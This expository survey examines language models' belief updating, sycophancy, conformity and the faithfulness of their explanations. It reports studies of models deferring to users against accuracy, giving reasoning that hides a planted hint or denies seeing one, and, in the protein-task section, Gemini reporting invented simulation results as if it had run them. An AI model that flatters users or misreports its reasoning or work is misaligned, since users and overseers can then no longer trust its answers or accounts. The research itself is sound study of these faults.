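When the two Gemma models could see their answers, contrary advice left their confidence close to the ideal on average, or slightly too high. The researchers attribute this to two offsetting errors, in which the advice lowered confidence too much and the visible answer raised it. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, they estimate that the smaller Gemma gave contrary advice twice its proper weight. GPT-4o lost far too much confidence even when it could see its answer. Its confidence also fell by 0.15 when the second prompt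 hid its answer and contained no advice, so up to half of its shortfall after contrary advice with the answer hidden may have been unrelated to the advice.

Contrary advice had 3.40 times its ideal effect on the larger Gemma and 2.44 times on GPT-4o, while supporting advice had 1.26 and 1.08 times its ideal effect. The reasoning model o1-preview also tended to keep visible answers, changing 18.1 per cent of them compared with 42.6 per cent of hidden ones, but OpenAI does not release the probabilities needed to measure the model's confidence. A small DeepSeek model did not follow advice sensibly. On a divisibility task, it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2 per cent of trials) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7 per cent). The later journal version, by Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and others, retains both main conclusions, that models tend to keep visible answers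 and that they give too much weight to contrary advice.

### Why the visible answer mattered

Gemma might have kept its visible answers by copying them without considering the question again. To test this, the researchers gave it an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its correct answer in the transcript with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of these planted errors but only 8.8 per cent of its own correct answers. It was therefore reading the question again, at least when the right answer was obvious. This is weaker evidence about the latitude questions, where the model was often unsure and may have been more likely to copy.

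Another possibility was that Gemma gives more weight to text in the prompt than to what it learned in training, which would favour a visible answer. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities with four-letter names and their latitudes in the prompt, so that the relevant facts were there as well as the answer. Gemma still changed fewer visible answers (17.2 per cent) than hidden ones (33.2 per cent). The researchers report in the main text that the bias was about as large as before, but in a supplementary caption they describe it as significantly smaller. The raw gap shrank from 19.4 to 16.0 percentage points, so the extra weight given to prompt text may explain a little of the bias but not most of it.

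In the last of these experiments, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The preference disappeared: Gemma switched answers in 33.2 per cent of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that Gemma sticks to an answer because the answer is its own, which they attribute to a drive for self-consistency.

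There is good evidence that attribution matters, though the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which was a reason to give its answer less weight. The "drive" is more speculative. Speakers in ordinary text usually stand by what they have just said, so a model trained to predict text would learn this pattern. It would have less reason to predict that one speaker will stand by another's answer. The pattern would produce the same results whether or not the model had anything that deserved to be called a drive.

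### How much of the error comes from the calculation

The ideal observer assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's. But according to the prompt, the adviser "has been trained on exactly the same dataset", and two models with the same training would probably share many of their mistakes. Suppose Gemma is right 80 per cent of the time, and the adviser is right in 80 per cent of those cases but in only 30 per cent of the cases where Gemma is wrong. The adviser is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. After contrary advice, the odds that Gemma is right are 4 × 0.2/0.3, which gives a confidence of 0.73 instead of the 0.63 found by assuming independence. After supporting advice, they are 4 × 0.8/0.7, which gives 0.82 instead of 0.90.

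On these assumptions, contrary advice should have moved Gemma even less, so the ratio of 2.58 understates its overreaction. Supporting advice should hardly have moved it, so its response to agreement, which seemed sensible, was an overreaction too. Shared training could also justify a larger reaction. If the two models find the same questions easy, the adviser might be right 85 per cent of the time on questions where Gemma's confidence is 0.80, and its disagreement should then lower Gemma's confidence to 0.41. The exact ratios therefore depend on what Gemma ought to have assumed about the adviser. It is harder to think of a reasonable assumption that would justify Gemma's overreaction to an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss.

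The prompt may have encouraged the error by defining the accuracy figure to mean that the adviser's answer "has a 70% chance of being correct". A reader who adopted that probability and ignored her earlier confidence would put 0.30 on the other option, close to the 0.37 in the illustration. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same reading would make supporting advice lower a confidence of 0.80 to 0.70, and Gemma's confidence rose.

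The difference between 2.58 and 1.095 is also partly due to the scale, because confidence cannot go above 1. If a model exaggerated all advice equally, multiplying every change in log odds by 2.29, its confidence in the worked case would fall to 0.37 after contrary advice, 2.58 times the ideal fall. After supporting advice, it would rise to 0.97, only 1.60 times the ideal rise. Gemma's ratio for supporting advice was lower than 1.60, so Gemma probably did give contrary advice extra weight, but the two published ratios may overstate the difference.

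Temperature has a much greater effect. The researchers measured confidence at a temperature of 3.3 but sampled Gemma's answers at a temperature of 1, where a confidence of 0.80 becomes a probability of 0.99. Opposing advice from a source that is right 70 per cent of the time should lower that probability by only 0.013, to 0.977. The illustrative final confidence of 0.37 becomes 0.14, a fall of 0.85, which is about 64 times the ideal. The same logits can therefore imply a change 2.58 times or 64 times the ideal, depending on the temperature. Confidence matches accuracy at 3.3, which is a good reason to prefer that temperature.

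Using the confidence a model states would avoid the problem of temperature but create another. In a study of stated confidence and commitment, Kumaran statistically removed what stated confidence shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. If a researcher used a stated 80 per cent as the prior in Bayes' theorem and the model's final confidence differed from the result, she could not tell whether the model had misjudged the evidence or the 80 per cent was the wrong prior.

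### Agreement with a model's own expectations

The advice study supplied the strength of the evidence in the prompt. Researchers can also take it from the model, by checking how probable the model finds the evidence under each hypothesis and whether its confidence moves to match. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, developed a measure of this called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. One of their examples concerns a speaker whose favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare and who says "I prefer reading social observers." For two hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, they calculate

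$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)} \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The coefficient is the correlation between the two quantities over 6,460 cases in ten categories. The probabilities are the model's token probabilities at a temperature of 1. To get $P(x\mid c_1)$, the researchers put the author first and measure the probability of the remark about social observers. To get $P(c_1\mid x)$, they put the remark first and measure the probability of the author's name. A model's design does not guarantee that the probabilities from the two orders will be consistent.

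Suppose the model assigns the remark eight times as high a probability after Austen as after Shakespeare. The expected update is the natural logarithm of 8, or 2.08. If the remark only doubles Austen's odds against Shakespeare, from 1:2 to 1:1, the observed update is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The model has moved in the right direction, but only a third as far as its own probabilities imply it should.

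The study covered models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Every model scored above zero, and larger ones generally scored higher. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.477, and a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion weights scored 0.743. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. Lukas Fluri and colleagues had earlier found no such improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues think this may be because Fluri's team measured the size of errors instead of a correlation.

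A model that always moved exactly a third as far as it should would have a perfect correlation coefficient of 1, because correlation ignores a constant multiplier. The models did move too little. The slope relating observed to expected updates would be 1 for an ideal observer, but it ranged from 0.295 to 0.482 in the models the study lists in detail. Between 64 and 76 per cent of their updates went in the right direction. A high coefficient therefore shows that a model's probabilities fit together fairly well, but not that the model responds strongly enough to evidence.

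Gemma and GPT-4o responded too strongly to contrary advice, while the models Imran's team tested responded too weakly to evidence in general. Kumaran's team suggests that training on human preferences may make models too ready to defer. This would fit the difference, because none of the models Imran's team tested had such training. But the two studies also used different kinds of evidence, questions and scales, so comparing them cannot show that training caused the difference. Imran's team also notes that token probabilities may be a poor guide to any belief that affects a model's actions. In the Austen example, these probabilities concern only what an imaginary speaker will write next.

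### Working out the answer on request

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first asked whether the probabilities that newer models state are consistent enough to count as a set of beliefs. They used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. If an agent gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and its only alternative 0.5, it should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the first happens and 0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. The two tickets cost 1.10 together but are certain to return only 1. A model's probabilities are also inconsistent if it rates a film as more likely to score at least 95 per cent with critics than at least 90 per cent, or if it gives different probabilities for two descriptions of the same event.

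The researchers asked three models for probabilities in 30 forecasting scenarios. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the answers allowed a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) more than half the time for nearly every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers suggest that the models understand the rules but have no lasting representation that connects one chat with another.

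This fits the idea that, if anything holds a belief here, it is the system as it runs in a single conversation. But a model that can see its earlier figures can also choose new ones to match. If it has just given one of two outcomes 0.6, it can subtract to get 0.4 for the other, whatever it would have said in a fresh chat. Consistency within one chat therefore shows that the model follows the rules of probability, but it is only weak evidence that the model had settled credences before anyone asked.

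The researchers then tested updating in an invented world with eight classes of protein. The prompt gave a starting probability for each class, the exact chances of every experimental result, and the results so far. The model had to state the new probabilities. Filbry and colleagues compared its distribution $q$ with the correct one, $p$, using a standard measure of the difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

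The measure is zero when the two match and becomes large when a model assigns almost no probability to a class that the evidence leaves open. If two classes are equally likely, a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to one of them scores 0.51, and a model that assigns 0.999 scores 2.76.

Models that had to answer without reasoning were far from the correct distribution after only a few experiments. They eventually gave the true class at least 30 points less probability than an ideal observer that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, recent models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that a harder version required a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported invented results as if it had. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and performed about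 as well as the ideal observer.

This result does not show that reasoning models revise their own confidence correctly, because the protein task supplied the starting probabilities and the model had no confidence of its own to revise. A second task, a version of Twenty Questions about animals, came closer to testing this. The researchers based the ideal on the model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. Reasoning helped there too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Neither task involved a source that contradicted an answer the model had already given. The only reasoning model in the advice study, o1-preview, was still much less likely to change an answer when it could see that answer.

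### Updates inside the network

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined updating in three games with hidden information. In the simplest, a model repeatedly chooses between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The others are a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which players must work out which of them doesn't know a secret word. The researchers trained probes to predict the hidden facts from the model's internal activity just before each move, and asked the model about the same facts. In most cases the probes were more accurate than the model's answers.

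The researchers applied the coherence coefficient to both readouts. Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 80 per cent of the time and another plays it 40 per cent of the time. Each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, in round 15 as much as in round 2. In the early rounds, the updates the probes detected were much closer to Bayes' theorem than those the model stated. Both later became worse, and the coefficient for the internal updates fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the simplest game and by the third turn of the other two. In Llama 3.1 70B, the internal updates began at about the right size and then became too small.

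A probe that reads something like the average of the opponent's past moves would produce this pattern. The fifteenth move changes an average much less than the second does, whereas Bayes' theorem gives each move the same weight. In that case, the model might be estimating the opponent's habits reasonably well even though the probe's reading didn't change as an ideal observer's estimate would. However, a similar predictor working directly from the game's history was close to chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the probes were not simply doing the inference themselves.

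Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in a technical sense from game theory, for the estimate of a hidden fact that a simple probe can extract from the activity that feeds into the model's next move. They say they don't mean belief as cognitive scientists use the word, and they don't assume that the model uses the estimate. Often it seems not to have used it. In the simplest game, the best response to the extracted estimate would have earned more than the model's own play about 95 per cent of the time. Steering the activity towards a different estimate in that game brought the model's play closer to the matching strategy in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The effects were weaker in the other games. A state can therefore follow Bayes' theorem quite well but have much less influence on action than a belief should.

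### What a departure from Bayes' theorem means

Measuring the gap between a model's updates and the ideal doesn't require the model to have beliefs. An engineer could run a spam filter's scores through the same formula, find that they rise too far whenever a message contains the word "free", and correct the filter without wondering what it believes. The filter would be faulty, but nobody would call it irrational. Likewise, measuring underconfidence in Gemma doesn't show that it has any confidence to be mistaken about. Calling the gap irrational adds the assumption that the model has beliefs and that the rules of rational updating apply to it, which Hofweber and his colleagues doubt for current models.

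Large enough departures from what the evidence requires might instead be evidence that a model has no beliefs. Interpretivists rely on predictions that normally assume a system responds to evidence more or less sensibly. The small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed, which gives an interpretivist very little basis for attributing beliefs to it. Gemma's departures were more orderly. It changed its mind more often when its initial confidence was lower and when the adviser was more accurate, as a believer would. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to its confidence on factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether its answer was visible, and the same model closely fitted its confidence on mathematical questions. Errors this orderly don't count against the view that Gemma has beliefs, but they don't establish it, because the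 statistical model predicts equally well if "confidence" is merely the name of a number.

The departure might also come from how researchers measure the model's confidence. They can test this by measuring the same updates in several ways, as Sobotka's team did. In their early rounds, the probe was close to the ideal but the model's statements were not, so the statements alone would have misrepresented what the network had computed. An error that appeared in token probabilities, stated confidence and choices would be much harder to attribute to measurement. Gemma's response to the coin-tossing adviser comes closest to such an error, because it appeared in both the model's answers and its final confidence.

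People depart from Bayes' theorem too, and we don't usually infer that they have no beliefs. In a 2007 experiment by Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon, which Kumaran's team describes, people watched a field of moving dots, chose between two directions, and then estimated the exact direction. Their choices strongly biased their estimates. Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli explained this with a model in which people commit to a choice and stop keeping track of the alternatives. This is less accurate than following Bayes' theorem, but it takes less effort and keeps later decisions consistent with earlier ones. Departing from the theorem can therefore be sensible for a believer with limited resources.

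Gemma's pattern only partly matches the human one. Both people and Gemma favour their own earlier choices, but people tend to seek out and favour information that agrees with what they already think, whereas Gemma gave too much weight to information that disagreed. It remains an open question what the shared preference can prove about models, and the experiments behind it are not equivalent because those on people had no version of the hidden condition.

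## Whether a model can be influenced or only made to agree

Gemma often changed its answer after advice from a source no better than a coin toss. The advice influenced Gemma at least in a weak causal sense, in which anything that changes a system's output influences it. Any program can be influenced in this sense, as a thermostat is by the weather. Nobody disputes that every word of a prompt can influence a model this way.

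When people talk about influencing each other, they usually mean more than a change in belief. Someone who learns from a map that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia has changed a belief because of evidence. Someone who gives in because the other person is her boss, or has raised his voice, is responding to who is speaking or how forcefully. These can be hard to separate because a speaker's identity is often evidence too. A geographer's opinion about capitals deserves more weight than a stranger's, and a person who insists is perhaps a little more likely to have checked. Influence is distinctively social when someone responds to a speaker more strongly than the speaker's opinion warrants as evidence.

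### Compliance and acceptance in people

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student among a group of actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. On most trials the actors all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 subjects made errors on 36.8 per cent of those trials, and that 44 close replications averaged 25 per cent. Franzen and Mader's own replication at the University of Bern found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. When they replaced the lines with political questions, 38 per cent of answers conformed.

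An error rate cannot show whether the subjects changed their minds, so Asch interviewed them afterwards. In *Group Pressure and the Modification of Judgments* (1952), he wrote that he wanted to know whether a subject who yielded had "abandoned his judgment deliberately or compulsively". Some had concluded that the majority must be right and their own eyes wrong. Others knew the right answer and went along so as not to stand out. Some later summaries mention only the second group, such as *Making better decisions in groups*, which describes the subjects as yielding although they privately knew the answer. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that the artificial task left room for real doubt, and that about 68 per cent of answers were independent on the trials where the majority was wrong.

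A subject complied if he gave the majority's answer while privately keeping his own, and accepted the answer if he came to believe it. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished three similar processes. Compliance is outward agreement, and internalisation is close to acceptance. In identification, which lies between them, a person adopts a view because of his relationship with someone who holds it. In a later account of the theory, Kelman contrasts temporary, superficial changes with lasting ones that become part of a person's beliefs and values.

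### Tests for the Canberra exchange

Suppose the model has switched from Canberra to Sydney after the user's objection. Comparing conversations with and without the objection can establish only causal influence. Researchers can go further by attributing the opinion to someone else, as in "My cousin Tom says it's Sydney." Tom's opinion is probably about as good evidence as the user's, but Tom isn't in the conversation, so the model can't be agreeing to please him. If the model switches only when the user holds the view, it is probably responding to more than evidence.

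Researchers can test whether the model accepted the new answer by again reading a truth probe and asking for an itinerary for a visit to the Australian parliament. If either still points to Canberra, the model probably only complied. A probe that switches to Sydney suggests acceptance, though perhaps only briefly, as with the false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted by instruction. An itinerary for Sydney is harder to interpret, because the same user will read it. The model might still be going along with him, or it might be repeating a city already in the transcript.

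A researcher could also ask a person again in private a week later. If the person went back to their first answer, that would suggest they had only complied. A model going back to its first answer in a new conversation would not suggest this, because the new conversation contains no trace of the old one. If Australia had moved its capital last month and the user had shown the model the official announcement, the model would still say Canberra in the next conversation, even if it had fully accepted the news. Kelman's contrast between temporary and lasting change therefore has to apply within one conversation, for example to what the model does after the user drops the subject.

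### Deference to the user

Researchers call a model's agreement sycophancy when it pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is hard to measure because a user's opinion is also evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be responding sensibly. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) address this by comparing how models respond to a user's view with how they respond to a third party's. They asked models how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a particular country would find an action acceptable.

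Each model stated a probability in three conditions. In the neutral case it saw only some relevant evidence. In the others it saw the same evidence together with an opinion, which belonged either to a named person ("Maria believes…") or to the user ("I believe…"). The extra effect of the user is the difference in log odds between the last two:

$$\text{user effect}=\log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{third party}}}{1-p_{\text{third party}}}$$

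Suppose a model's probability for a claim is 0.60 in the neutral case, 0.62 after Maria gives her opinion and 0.75 after the user gives the same opinion. Maria's opinion raises the log odds by 0.08, and the user's raises them by a further 0.61. If Maria and the user are equally likely to be right, the extra 0.61 is sycophancy.

The table gives the average results. The third-party columns show the shift from the neutral case, and the user columns show the further shift when the opinion is the user's. Atwell and colleagues either asked for each probability once or took five samples.

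| Model | Third party, asked once | User, asked once | Third party, five samples | User, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.170 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | −0.078 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.025 | 0.205 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.210 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.480 | 0.079 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.115 |

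All the user effects are positive and statistically significant, but they differ greatly in size. Starting from 0.50, the single-question averages would take GPT-4o-mini to 0.58 after a third party's opinion and 0.60 after the user's. It mostly deferred to opinions in general, and it seems reasonable that it treated them roughly as it should treat a source that is right 58 per cent of the time. The same calculation takes the larger Llama model to 0.48 after a third party's opinion and 0.63 after the user's, so nearly all its movement came from the user. The size of the effect also depends on how the model is asked, since the smallest model's user effect fell from 1.163 to 0.350 with five samples.

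In a small test with the 3B Llama model, changing "I believe" to the stronger "I'm pretty sure" raised the user effect to 0.86 and the third-party effect to 0.25. Some of this increase is sensible, because people who are sure are more often right.

The comparison with a third party is imperfect. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning only Maria's opinion may imply that the user shares it, in which case the third-party figures already include some sycophancy. The user might also know more than Maria, for example about a conversation he took part in. Some of the extra shift would then be reasonable.

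Atwell and colleagues also measure whether the user's opinion makes a model's probabilities less rational. They ask the model how likely the outcome is and how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome. They then combine these figures using Bayes' theorem and compare the result with the model's final probability. If the correct result in the example were 0.67, the neutral answer of 0.60 would be 0.07 too low and the answer of 0.75 would be 0.08 too high. If the user's opinion had moved the model only to 0.65, the error would have fallen to 0.02 by luck.

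This measure separates deference from sycophancy less well than the comparison with Maria does. The calculation includes the evidence but not the opinion, so it gives even a well-informed opinion no weight. Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy increases the error of models that already overreact to evidence. But they counted cases in which the model's estimate was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further, so the error had to increase.

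One of their training experiments shows why the source of an opinion matters. They trained the smallest Llama model to give its most consistent answer whether the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. With a single question, its user effect fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but its third-party effect rose from −0.042 to 0.657. The model had largely stopped treating the user as special, but it now deferred to third parties as well.

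BASIL gives good evidence that the probabilities models state depend on who holds an opinion. This evidence does not favour either compliance or acceptance as the explanation, because Atwell and colleagues use "belief" to mean the stated probability and make no assumption about internal states.

### Pressure from a group

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which people follow others who may know better, from normative influence, in which people follow others to fit in. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, use these labels for an Asch-style test of six current models, without claiming that models feel social pressure. They asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a phrase such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest", for which GPT-6 Luna most often wrote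 "relentless". The model then chose between words from a list, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

With ten participants, models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if it was another word they had often written themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never written but close in meaning to their favourite, 24 for a less similar word, and zero for a word that changed the sentence's meaning. For words the models had often written, Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest increase, at 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest, at 73.

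Asch's subjects gave plainly wrong answers about a third of the time, whereas these models almost never switched to a distant word. Their behaviour looks more like using other people's choices to decide between acceptable answers than like giving way against one's better judgement, which is some evidence against compliance. However, several words can fit each blank, so a model that switches between them hasn't given up anything it held to be true. The experiment also had no condition that repeated the group's word without attributing it to anyone. Repetition alone can't explain the results, since the distant words were repeated just as often with almost no effect, but it might have made the models more likely to choose words that fitted.

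*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. Of the six models tested, four voted with their peers more often when names were included, and five did so more often when evaluation was included. The paper interprets both results as normative conformity. Both are evidence of social influence, but a model could have learned from human writing that people agree more when they are being judged, and could reproduce that pattern without holding back an opinion of its own.

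### Signs of sycophancy inside the network

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines whether models represent two kinds of sycophancy separately. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a user's false claim but accepts it after the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, a model gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's view. The researchers trained probes to recognise one kind and tested them on the other, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

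In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on factual cases scored 0.98 on new factual cases and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.61. Steering Gemma with a pattern built from either kind of case also worked well on the other kind. In Llama, steering changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points when the pattern came from opinion cases, but by only 19 when it came from factual cases. Gemma therefore seems to have one largely shared representation of sycophancy on facts and opinions, while Llama seems to have more separate ones.

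This does not favour either compliance or acceptance, because a model could have one or several representations of giving way whether or not its beliefs about the facts also changed. Baez and colleagues also recorded the activity at the end of the model's reply, after the concession was already in the text, so the probes may partly have detected what the model had just written.

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the point at which reasoning models give in to a user's wrong answer. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights answered school science questions after a conversation in which the user shared personal worries and then suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that a model usually got right without this pressure. To test a sentence in the model's reasoning, he had the model continue 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after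 it. If including the sentence lowered the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points, he called it a sycophantic anchor.

In one conversation, the user says a tsunami destroyed her grandmother's village and wrongly suggests tidal waves as an answer to a question about tectonic plate boundaries. The model at first favours the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Then it writes a sentence that mentions the village and favours tidal waves, and its preference for the right answer drops from +5.4 to −2.4 on a logarithmic scale where zero means the two answers are equally likely.

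The model's preference for earthquakes reversed as it reasoned. This is slight evidence of acceptance, because a model that had only complied might be expected to go on favouring earthquakes while preparing to say something else. But Duszenko measured the preference by adding "the answer is" to the reasoning and reading the probability of each option, which may show only which answer the model was about to give the user.

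He also compared probes on the models' internal activity with a classifier that used only the words in each sentence. In the Llama-based model, the probe identified anchors with 91.9 per cent accuracy and the word-based classifier with 76.7 per cent. Duszenko concludes that this model's sycophancy involves an internal shift that is not visible in the text. In a Falcon model, the word-based classifier was more accurate, at 75.9 per cent against the probe's 67.2 per cent. The word-based classifier ignores word order and meaning, so a careful reader might notice much of what it missed.

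Duszenko hypothesises that a sycophantic model has to suppress its knowledge of the right answer, and that this suppression leaves the internal trace. If he is right, the trace is a sign of compliance. But a probe that recognises anchors doesn't show what else the model represents at that moment. He also argues that sycophancy develops during the reasoning, because probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt than later. In the smallest model, however, accuracy was already 68.3 per cent at the end of the prompt and rose only to 76.8, so the prompt may have largely determined whether the model would be sycophantic.

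*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) provides the best evidence of something like compliance. Buchan presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations, for example "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and share its genuine opinion. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as tea or coffee, it usually agreed with whichever side the user took, and its average agreement was 93 per cent. That figure fell to 5 per cent when Buchan asked neutrally whether it agreed with the statement, and to 2 per cent when he told it to act as an expert giving an honest assessment of a user's claim.

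A settled preference for tea cannot explain why the model agreed with both sides, and the user gave no reasons that might have changed its mind. The neutral prompt left out both "I think" and the friendly tone, so it does not show which mattered. The expert prompt still mentioned a user's claim, which suggests that the role mattered. The model was much firmer about facts. Even as a casual friend, it agreed with claims such as "the Earth is flat" less than 6 per cent of the time.

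Buchan then steered the model away from agreement. This reduced its agreement on the seven topics by 89 per cent, but its agreement with true statements by only 14 per cent. The two kinds of agreement also involved different patterns of internal activity. However, most of the seven topics were matters of taste, so these patterns may reflect the difference between taste and fact rather than the difference between pleasing someone and believing a claim. The agreement was shallow and depended on the social setting, which suggests compliance more than acceptance. The results do not show that the model was hiding another opinion, since it endorsed neither side when questioned neutrally.

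Different patterns of internal activity are also weak evidence of different motives. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had a Gemma model agree with users while playing characters who wanted harmony, approval or an escape from conflict. A classifier identified the character from the replies with 57.8 per cent accuracy, while probes on the internal activity were always right. But each character had its own instructions, so the probes could have been detecting differences in the instructions. Probes still reached 96.7 per cent accuracy without those instructions, but the situations then described different kinds of pressure, which the probes could also have detected. Removing the patterns hardly changed the model's behaviour. Jain and colleagues do not claim that the model has the human motives, and their results do not favour either compliance or acceptance as the explanation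 for its agreement.

### Whether compliance requires a belief

Saying that the model merely complied in the Canberra exchange implies that it still believed the capital was Canberra while it wrote Sydney. Anyone who doubts that models have beliefs should therefore reject both this description and the claim that the model accepted the new answer. A search engine that shows hotels in Sydney after someone types "Sydney" has neither changed its mind nor hidden its real opinion. A sceptic can still accept every number in BASIL, because social influence on a model's statements requires only that the statements change depending on the speaker.

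Some experiments assign models a private belief. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave model-based agents beliefs that opposed a group's norm and told them to balance honesty with social awareness. Average conformity ranged from 64 to 94 per cent across the eight models. Even with GPT-4o-mini, which conformed least, most of the dissenting agents kept quiet in 69 of 100 scenarios. Because each private belief was a sentence in the prompt, a sceptic can argue that the models wrote convincing dialogue for characters who comply.

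The sceptic's argument depends on models lacking beliefs, and the case for that is weaker for plain facts than for matters of taste. Some large models have a belief-like state about well-known facts, which could persist after the model concedes the point. On tea and coffee, Buchan's model may have had no opinion to hold back. Similarly, someone who has never thought about a football team may nod when a friend praises it, without either accepting the opinion or hiding a different one.

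Even if the network still represented Canberra as the capital, that would not prove the model was only complying. On Marks and colleagues' account, the network could keep that information while writing an Assistant who has sincerely changed its mind, and the itinerary would then send the visitor to Sydney. If the itinerary sent the visitor to Canberra, it would be much more natural to say that the model had only gone along with the user.

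## Whether a model can be candid about why it changed its answer

If the model in the Canberra exchange was only going along with the user, it was not being candid when it replied that he was right and that it was now less sure. But a model that really had revised its view could also give a misleading account of why. The reply is candid only if there is a state or cause to report, the report is accurate because the model has some access to that state or cause, and the model leaves out nothing that matters.

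The reply could meet these conditions for one of its claims and fail them for the other. "I am less sure" has to describe a state of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found a reasonable candidate in Gemma, an assessment that forms after an answer and affects the confidence the model later states. If a state like this weakened after the objection, the claim would be accurate, but perhaps only by luck if the model wrote it because people who concede a point usually add something similar. "You are right" offers a reason for the change. If the main cause was the word "Sydney" in the user's message, as Tran's results suggest it might be, the reply leaves it out.

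A model's report of why it changed its answer can be false, unfaithful, insincere or uninformed, and these faults are easy to confuse. A false report can still be candid if the model believes it. A report is unfaithful if the reasons it gives did not produce the answer, even if they are good reasons. It is insincere if the model states something it doesn't believe. It is uninformed if the model has no access to what it is describing and writes a typical explanation instead, in which case the model may not be hiding anything. Someone who doubts that models have beliefs cannot call a report insincere, but can still show that it is unfaithful.

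### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they can't check its explanation directly. In a hint test, they supply a cause themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged this. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

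The method goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its step-by-step explanation. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which some models went further, stating that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

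Young's rates were higher, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not consistently score higher. The rates also depended on the kind of hint and on how Young scored the reasoning. The main scores came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The alternative method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

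| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
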